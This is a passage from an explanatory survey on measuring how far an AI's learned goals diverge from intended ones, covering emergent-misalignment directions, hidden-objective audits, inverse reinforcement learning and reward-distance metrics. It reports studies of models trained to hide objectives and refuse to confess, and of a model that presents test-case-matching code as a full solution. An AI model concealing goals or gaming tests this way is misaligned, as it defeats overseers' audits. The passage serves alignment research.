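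where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if both models consider the same inputs similar to each other, and 0 if their patterns of similarity are unrelated. Reordering the units doesn't affect it, which solves the problem of the swapped network.

Because of this tolerance, CKA can miss changes that affect behavior. Suppose one unit tracks the topic of a request, with a standard deviation of 10, and another, independent of the first, tracks whether the request is dangerous, with a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of the second unit, CKA is still exactly 1, although every later layer that relies on this unit now treats dangerous requests as safe. If fine-tuning deletes the unit, CKA is 0.99995. CKA mostly reflects the features that vary most, and a feature that determines whether behavior is good or bad may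 vary very little.

The third method looks for a *direction*, meaning a particular combination of activations that stands for a concept. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer. They averaged the activations over each answer and calculated

$$v = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \left( \bar{h}_i^{\,\text{misaligned}} - \bar{h}_i^{\,\text{aligned}} \right)$$

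where $\bar{h}_i$ is the average activation for an answer to question $i$. Anything else that differs systematically between the two sets of answers also ends up in $v$. If the misaligned answers are blunter, for example, part of the direction stands for bluntness. Haseeb and Tahir therefore treat it as a tool for tracing components and not as a measure of misalignment.

They traced it to *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. In three small models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, three of the five heads that contributed most were in the same positions in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model.

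| Training data | Misaligned answers, model unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing components and checking whether behavior changes gives stronger evidence than similarity alone, because it tests whether the model uses what the researchers found. The test covered only nine questions.

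### Does "misaligned" have a direction?

If all misaligned models shared one direction, developers could tell how badly a new model's goals had gone wrong by measuring how far it had moved along that direction. Earlier work had suggested that such a shared direction exists, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from different models. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

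In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between directions depends on the training data. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice became less misaligned when the researchers removed the medical-advice direction from its activations, but more misaligned when they removed the insecure-code direction.

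Similarity also depends on how the activations are scaled. Drake and Eberstadt measured a similarity of 0.57 between their financial and sports directions, but it fell to 0.04 when they rescaled the activations so that no direction varied more than any other. Most of the original similarity came from directions in which activations vary a lot whatever the text is about.

The direction of a change can still carry information that its distance lacks. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, adjusting every weight moved the activations 1.75 times as far as a rank-1 update did. But the rank-1 update moved them toward the misaligned direction, while adjusting every weight moved them slightly away from it, which matches the difference in behavior.

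Pushing a model away from that direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a smaller model on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose in all three training seeds, from 24% to 50% on average. Pushing in random directions did not raise it. They think training compensated for the push by relying even more on the misaligned direction. Nadaf instead removed a group of such directions from the activations throughout training, so that training could not restore them. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference.

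Distance between activations is more useful for predicting where a learned change will spread. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations, recorded before any harmful training, to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training question. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and data. The correlations come from the best layer for each combination, though many layers showed the pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. This kind of distance helps predict where a model will misbehave once someone knows that its training data was harmful, but it compares situations, not goals.

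### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors of a real system don't know what objective they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden objective under that condition. They trained a language model with a reward model that it could exploit, then trained it further to conceal the resulting objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it. This shows that a search can succeed, but the test used only one model, and nobody can repeat it with teams who already know the answer.

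In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. After investigating a model, the agent makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeds if at least one is right.

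The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied text openings for the model to continue, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or modify activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then falsely reported faults.

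One of the hidden behaviors was writing code that recognizes the test cases of an impossible problem and presenting it as a complete solution, much like the program that memorized leap years. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits activations into features people can often interpret, found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this relevant clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and didn't identify the behavior. The same tool helped with models skeptical of AI regulation, raising successes from one in 16 runs to eight, though two of the prompting tools reached 15.

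A stronger investigator might learn more from the same clues. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviors implanted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than goals that arise gradually in ordinary training.

### Two AIs that made people happy

Auditors should expect to find different things depending on the kind of goal an AI has learned. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, describes two hypothetical AIs. The first pursues a slightly wrong concept of happiness, so an auditor might find a single concept that guides its choices and compare it with the human one. The second has mixed drives that merely balanced out near happiness during training. It has no such concept to compare, and even if an auditor finds an accurate concept of happiness in it, that concept has no special role in what the AI does.

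Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" for both, especially the second. He makes a comparison with human evolution. People who use contraception are not misapplying a concept of reproductive fitness, because their ancestors never had that concept and never pursued fitness.

Several commenters on the essay defend the word. One reads it as a neutral description of a system that is rewarded in some situations during training and then acts in others, with "mis" meaning only that the programmer intended something else. Another says the term refers to the goal an observer would ascribe to the system to predict its behavior, regardless of the system's internal workings. An image classifier that learned to recognize snow instead of huskies has generalized wrongly in this sense, although nobody would say it has intentions. Both AIs misgeneralize on this reading, which also fits the definition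 of a learned goal used for CoinRun.

Another objection is that the first AI doesn't misgeneralize at all. This is right if the reward would count drugged people as happy, because the AI would still be doing well by its reward and the fault would lie with whoever specified it. But if the reward was only ever applied to jokes and flowers, there may be no definite answer to how it would score opiates, and then it is hard to distinguish a badly specified goal from a badly learned one.

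The disagreement over the word "goal" matters mainly for measurement. A researcher who defines goals by behavior can compare the two AIs without examining their internals. Repairing the AIs, however, requires finding out which kind each one is, because each kind needs a different repair.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't make them happy in the sense that anyone intends. Soares argues that an AI can have this knowledge without acting on it, which is his answer to the popular reply that a smart AI would know better than to behave as in stories like the one about opiates. Con artists, for example, understand honesty very well and use that understanding to lie. An AI's accurate concept of happiness may develop because it helps to predict what people say and do, while rewards shape a separate set of features that select the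 AI's actions. As long as the concept and these features agree in training, nothing forces the features to match the concept.

Finding an accurate concept of benefit inside a model does not show that the model pursues benefit. To show that, an auditor would have to intervene, for example by altering the concept and checking whether the model's choices change accordingly.

Still, having the concept may make pursuing it more likely. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that language models learn from human text before they are trained to behave in particular ways, so training can attach motives to concepts they already have, such as helpfulness and honesty. Evolution couldn't do this with reproductive fitness, because humans acquired that concept far too late. Carlsmith also cites the many humanlike representations that researchers have found inside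 models, but warns that researchers are more likely to notice those than strange ones. He accepts that knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation and thinks AI motives may still turn out quite alien. His main reason for hope is a separate one, that some motives can be safe without being exactly right.

Emergent misalignment offers some support for his point about early concepts, but the evidence isn't very reassuring. Nadaf found the directions he later removed by having an untouched model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Adding it to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So the model had something like a concept of a reckless speaker before any harmful training, and that concept could drive its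 behavior once something activated it. If training tends to build motives out of existing concepts, the result depends on which concept best fits the rewarded examples, and human text contains many bad characters as well as good ones.

Li and colleagues dispute that the model takes on such a character as a whole. In emergent misalignment, a model's answers become less harmful with distance from the training data, but they found no such decline when they instructed a model to be evil. Rewriting the same training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, also cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. If the model had simply inferred that the author was malicious, it should have reacted much the same way to both formats.

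## Distance measured in behavior

A model affects people only through its behavior, so developers can compare a trained system's policy directly with one that pursues the intended goal perfectly. They have to choose how much weight to give each situation, and that choice can determine whether two policies look nearly identical or far apart.

### Three measures of behavior

The simplest measure is the share of situations in which two policies choose the same action. If the policies act partly at random, researchers can compare their action probabilities instead, for example by averaging the KL divergence between them over all situations. A third kind of measure compares how often each policy visits each state. Skalse and Abate (2024) mention versions of the last two in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

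Suppose a railway signal operator has to show red when the track ahead is occupied and green when it is clear. The track is occupied for one train in 1,000. A careless operator who always shows green matches a perfect operator 99.9% of the time, but each of his wrong signals causes a crash. A nervous operator always shows red when the track is occupied, but also for 5% of the trains that could safely proceed. He matches the perfect operator only 95% of the time, but his wrong signals only delay trains.

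Comparing probabilities doesn't necessarily help. If the careless operator shows red for 1% of the trains he should stop, his average divergence from the perfect operator is $0.001 \times \ln(1/0.01) \approx 0.005$. The nervous operator's is $0.999 \times \ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.051$, about eleven times as large. If the careless operator never showed red, his divergence would be infinite, although outcomes for passengers would barely change. Using the worst situation instead of the average reverses the ranking, giving 4.6 for the careless operator and 0.05 for the nervous one.

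Comparing the states visited can reveal the problem if the runs are long enough. Suppose a crash closes the line permanently. If the operator always shows green, the line is open for over 99% of a test with ten trains, but for only about 10% of a run with 10,000. However, this measure also counts harmless differences, such as an operator sending every train to platform 2 instead of platform 1.

Regret is unaffected by harmless differences in behavior because it measures only the loss according to the intended goal. But average regret still depends on how often the decisive situations occur, and they may be very rare in training.

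### Searching for the decisive situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose running example is the mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese, define these situations precisely. A level $\theta$ fails to distinguish the proxy $\tilde{R}$ from the intended goal $R$ if every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

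A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy goal loses more than some amount $C$ under the intended goal.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so it can neglect rare ones. The alternative is to train against an adversary, a program that selects the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. The aim is then to find the policy that achieves

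$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels and $G^{R}$ is the average regret. Against a mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would select only mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. This is because the mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy with a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix has no more than that on any other. The guarantee is weaker if the mouse can't see the whole maze, and it requires a reward that is still correct in the unusual levels.

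An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret would pick mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can succeed there, so the mouse would learn nothing. Agents trained this way didn't become competent in any kind of level.

For the main experiment, the researchers built three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Some agents trained on the fixed mix. Others trained with an adversary that stored and reused the levels with the highest estimated regret. The more advanced adversary, ACCEL, also made altered copies of the stored levels. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

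| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with the fixed mix | Lowest share at which ACCEL with exact regret worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% | 0.001% |

With the fixed mix, making 2% of levels distinguishing was enough in CoinRun, but two of these worlds needed 10%, so a share that is safe in one environment may be too low in another.

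The last column comes from agents whose adversary was given the best possible score in each level, computed by a separate program. Developers rarely have such a program. Without one, the adversary estimated regret by subtracting the current policy's average score from the highest score any agent had reached in the level so far. In the corner world, every regret-based method still worked with a share of 1%, a tenth of what the fixed mix needed. But in the world with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than the fixed mix. Agents rarely reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible score there was too low and the adversary missed the regret.

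A low score on distinguishing levels doesn't prove that an agent pursues the proxy, since it may be lost. The researchers therefore measured the proxy separately, without using it in training. They gave one point for reaching the corner or the dish, and in the third world they counted the keys an agent carried. Those levels had only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. When agents did badly by the intended goal, they generally did well by the proxy, and they also did well on ordinary levels, so they had remained capable but were following the wrong goal.

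The researchers encouraged this failure in one world by encoding the dish's position six times in the agent's input, which made the dish easier to learn than the cheese. Like the CoinRun results, these results are therefore weak evidence of how common such failures are.

An adversary also has to be able to find or create levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. When the training mix contained no such levels, the standard version of ACCEL had none to copy, and its edits didn't create any. A version that could also move the cheese prevented the failure even then. Its designers didn't have to specify the proxy, but they did have to let it change the cheese's position.

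The researchers tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Some successfully trained agents reached the cheese in almost every position but failed in a few. A high average score can easily hide these failures.

### Many goals behind one behavior

In the mouse experiment, the researchers knew both goals and could score behavior against each. People observing a trained system or a person usually have only the behavior and want to find the goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from a policy. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions produce the same policy.

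Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is better, and neither does moving reward between the possible results of one action, as long as the average stays the same. For example, a coin toss that gives a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average reward as one that gives 1 either way.

The remaining harmless change, *potential shaping*, works like a loan. The agent receives extra reward for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, with interest that exactly offsets the delay. In symbols,

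$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $\Phi$ gives the size of the loan for each state, and the discount $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

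An observer who only ever sees the best policy faces more ambiguity. A diner who always orders soup may like salad almost as much or may hate it. Mistakes can reduce this ambiguity. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that an agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can get after that action and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks better actions. Under this model, a diner who orders soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and liver 10% reveals how she ranks all three.

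If this model is exactly right, and the observer knows the discount and how actions affect the world, the behavior determines how the agent ranks all policies in that environment. The remaining ambiguity is harmless in that environment but may matter in one that works differently.

### A slightly wrong model of the agent

An observer's model of a person is never exactly right. For example, estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is slightly wrong.

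Let $f_{\gamma}(R)$ be the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward function $R$ and discount $\gamma$. The agent's true reward function is $R^*$ and its discount is $\gamma_2$, but the observer assumes $\gamma_1$. The observer therefore looks for a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed behavior under the wrong discount. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that for any $\gamma_1 \neq \gamma_2$ and any $\varepsilon < 0.5$, there are reward functions with

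$$f_{\gamma_1}(R_h) = f_{\gamma_2}(R^*) \quad \text{and} \quad d(R_h, R^*) > \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is the STARC distance, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. The result holds in every environment where actions make a difference, no matter how close the two discounts are.

Suppose a woman can walk straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Walking straight home is worth 0 to her. Stopping gives her 1 at the shop and nothing afterwards. Her discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes it is 0.98. From her choices, the observer correctly concludes that stopping is worth 1 more to her than walking straight home.

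However, a very different reward function, which assigns 197 to the shop and −200 to arriving home, fits her choices just as well. Stopping is worth $197 - 0.98 \times 200 = 1$ under the assumed discount, but $197 - 0.99 \times 200 = -1$ under her real discount. An assistant that adopted this reward function and planned with the right discount would send her straight home. Even if the observer's estimate of the discount were more accurate, larger rewards would produce the same error.

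The second reward function may look contrived, but it would suit someone who loves buying things and hates paying the bill.

Mistakes about how actions affect the world can be equally serious. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three results, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid. If the grid isn't slippery and every step goes straight, moving right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

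Skalse and Abate also prove that agents with very different goals can behave almost identically, even if the observer's model is right. This happens in every model in which a small change in reward causes only a small change in behavior. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational agents with $\beta = 1$ choose between A and B. One values A by 0.02 more than B, and the other values B by 0.02 more than A. The first chooses A 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%, so their behavior differs by only one percentage point even though their goals are opposite. Excluding agents with tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because large rewards can almost cancel out, as they do in the shop example.

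Some mistakes, such as being wrong about $\beta$, are harmless because they only rescale the inferred rewards and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The theorems also describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. If people's goals tend to be simple and the observer prefers simple explanations, the inferred reward may usually be close to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. A slightly wrong model can therefore support a good guess about someone's goal, but the observer can't be sure of it from behavior alone.

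### What further tests can exclude

Observers can learn more by watching the same agent in a different environment. Suppose roadworks add a step to the woman's walk home from the shop. If her rewards were 197 at the shop and −200 at home, with the assumed discount of 0.98, stopping would now be worth $197 - 0.98^2 \times 200 \approx 4.9$, and she should stop much more often. But stopping is still worth 1 to her and her habits don't change, so the observer can reject this reward function. Only a reward of 1 at the shop and 0 at home fits her behavior on both walks, even though the observer still assumes the wrong discount. Skalse and Abate cite a more general result by Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed for one common model of behavior that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity.

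This works only if she has the same goal on both walks. It also helps that the observer has a particular rival explanation in mind and can tell where the two explanations would lead to different choices. Tests of AI systems outside the training distribution work the same way. Moving the cheese can distinguish the goal "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but not from "go to the cheese unless nobody is watching".

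A test cannot distinguish between goals that recommend the same action in it, and nobody can run every test. The mouse's 13-by-13 grid allows more than $10^{50}$ arrangements of walls, and the map of blind spots covered one of them. Some situations that would reveal a system's goal are also impossible to stage safely, such as one in which the system really could take control of its own training. And a system that recognizes tests can behave well in them whatever its goal.

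Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers who find distinguishing levels can train the agent in them. If no such level is accessible before deployment, they suggest other methods, such as one studied by Trinh and colleagues in 2024. In that method, an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do. This doesn't require anyone to know the agent's goal, but the agent has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar. For example, a mouse that has only seen cheese in the corner would have to recognize cheese anywhere else as unfamiliar and ask for help.

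## Distance measured between reward functions

A test of behavior can compare two goals only in the situations it includes. A reward function gives a number $R(s,a,s')$ for every *transition*, a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, even one that no system has ever made. Researchers who have both the intended reward function and a learned one can therefore compare them directly.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the intended one. This takes a lot of computation, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) points out that it can also mislead. The policy may score badly because training failed, even though the learned reward was fine, or it may score well by luck. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward, which still ranks A first, ranks C above B. The agent goes to A. If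 A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

### Why ordinary distance fails

A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the straight-line distance between two such lists doesn't work as a measure of how different the reward functions are. If one reward function gives 1 for a coin and another gives 100, the distance is 99, yet both rank all policies identically because more coins are better under either. If one gives 0.001 for a coin and another gives -0.001, the distance is only 0.002, but the first trains an agent to collect coins and the second trains it to avoid them.

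A useful distance must not be affected by any change to the rewards that leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two such changes are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel from one step to the next. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which cancels the first step's $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. If the run continues forever, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can change it because it depends only on the starting state.

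Suppose an agent moves between home and an office, its true reward is always zero, and the office comes with a loan of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the shaped rewards are:

| From | To home | To the office |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 9 |
| Office | −10 | −1 |

An agent that goes to the office, stays for one step and returns home gets $9 - 0.9 \times 1 - 0.81 \times 10 = 0$, even though these numbers make going to the office look worthwhile. The shaped rewards are equivalent to zero reward, but an ordinary distance would put them far from zero.

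Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment, and that any other addition changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. For example, moving reward from one result of a coin toss to the other doesn't affect the best policies if the coin is fair, but can change them if it is biased.

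### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues believe that their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) was the first method to measure the distance between reward functions without training a policy. EPIC removes potential shaping (reward that is added at one step and offset later) and differences in scale, then measures the difference that remains.

To remove loans, it replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

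where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently of one another. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts a constant. A loan on $s$ changes the reward for this transition and the average for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The same happens for $s'$.

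In the example, the average reward is 4.5 for leaving home, −5.5 for leaving the office and −0.5 overall. The reward of 9 for going to the office becomes

$$9 + 0.9 \times (-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

and the other three rewards also become zero.

To compare two functions after this step, EPIC uses the *Pearson distance*,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two functions' adjusted rewards. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't affect it. But a correlation is an average over transitions, so researchers have to choose how much weight each transition gets. Gleave and colleagues call this choice the coverage distribution.

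Their main theorem limits the regret of an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$ instead of the best policy for the true reward $R_A$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards, and $K$ is how many times more often either policy might make a transition than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds in any environment with the same states and actions, including unseen ones. The regret approaches zero as the distance does.

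The factor multiplying the distance can be very large. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, $K$ can be as high as $100 \times 4 \times 100 = 40{,}000$ if all combinations of state, action and next state get equal weight. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is 64 million times the size of the rewards times the distance. Leaving out impossible moves reduces the 64 million to 640,000. The theorem proves that a small enough distance is safe, but measured distances are far too large for it to guarantee anything useful.

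### Four options and one trap

An agent makes a single choice among four options.

| Option | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −10 | 3 |

Nothing follows the choice, so there is no potential shaping to remove and the EPIC distance equals the Pearson distance. If all options have equal weight, the average true reward is −1.75 and the average learned reward is 1.5. The covariance is −3.625 and the variances are 23.19 and 1.25, so the correlation is $-3.625/\sqrt{23.19 \times 1.25} \approx -0.67$ and the distance is about 0.91.

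Now suppose that the coverage distribution comes from data in which option 4 hardly ever appears.

| Weight of option 4 | Weight of each other option | Correlation | Distance | Smallest possible $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.67 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3333 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 10,000 |

In every row, an optimizer picks option 4 and gets −10 instead of 2. The rows use the same reward functions and differ only in the weights, which the researcher can choose to make the distance as small as they like.

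The theorem remains true because $K$ rises as the distance falls. The bound on regret rises from several hundred in the top row to more than 10,000 in the bottom row, although the largest possible loss is 12. Readers who are given the distance without $K$ can't tell that the bound is this loose.

Gleave and colleagues constructed a similar case in their PointMaze task, where an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and a "mirage" reward, which is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They trained new agents on each reward, both in this maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

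| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, random and expert movement | True score, same maze | True score, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from an expert, by state | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from an expert, by state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
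| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good score, even in the altered maze. The mirage produced one of the two worst agents, but it was the closest to the true reward when the coverage distribution was random movement, because an agent moving at random rarely reaches the spot where the two rewards differ. With only an expert's movements, the distance was even smaller, 0.00005, because an expert has no reason to go there. The mixture worked because the expert's moves often took the agent around the wall and the random moves took it away from the goal.

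Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions as broadly as possible. This is sensible, but a mixture that happens to reach one trap may miss the next. They also acknowledge that no black-box test of a reward can predict anything about transitions the test doesn't visit.

### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages also include transitions that can't happen. If a home robot's states include its position, EPIC averages over steps in which the robot jumps instantly from the kitchen to the bedroom. A neural network that has learned a reward function from ordinary movements gives arbitrary rewards for such jumps, and these affect the distance.

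Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, avoid most of these jumps. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces EPIC's adjustment with

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $S'$ is now a state the agent can really reach from $s$, and $S''$ one it can reach from $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The last term can still pair two states that don't follow each other, but both lie near the original transition.

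They tested both distances in a game where an agent must avoid bouncing balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. In each environment, they learned one reward from numerical labels and one from comparisons, then trained policies on them. The distances below use random movement as coverage.

| Environment and learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
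| Bouncing balls, labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in the bouncing-ball game and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC placed both of the bouncing-ball rewards far from the true reward, although policies trained on them did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the worse reward as closer. To check that impossible transitions were responsible, Wulfe and colleagues trained another network on randomly paired states, which included such transitions. Its EPIC distance from the true reward in the bouncing-ball game was only 0.014.

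DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both environments, but the size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. In Reacher, the score fell by more than half when the distance rose from 0.050 to 0.064, while a distance of 0.110 in the other environment did no harm. A DARD distance may help someone choose between two rewards for the same task, but there is no general threshold below which a reward is good.

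DARD also requires a model of how the environment works and assumes that the environment will work the same way in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues found it poorly suited to tasks in which all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because the distance then mostly reflects noise. They give no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that impossible transitions can still influence DARD. In their example, the agent goes around a loop of three states whatever it does, so all policies are equally good. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions still have a positive DARD distance.

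### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. These metrics remove loans, like EPIC, and they also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible results. One way to do both at once is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $S'$ follows the real chances of each result and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that a fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. Any policy will do, including one that acts at random. The formula gives the advantage of taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Moving reward between heads and tails leaves this advantage unchanged as long as the average stays the same.

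The next step divides this list of advantages by its length, which removes scale. The distance between the two results is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1) \rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2) \rVert} \right\rVert$$

With straight-line (Euclidean) lengths, the distance between two reward functions runs from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 2, if they rank them in reverse order. Halving the distance makes it comparable with EPIC's scale from 0 to 1.

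Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy can expect under the true reward $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the learned reward $R_2$. If $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$ by the learned reward, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

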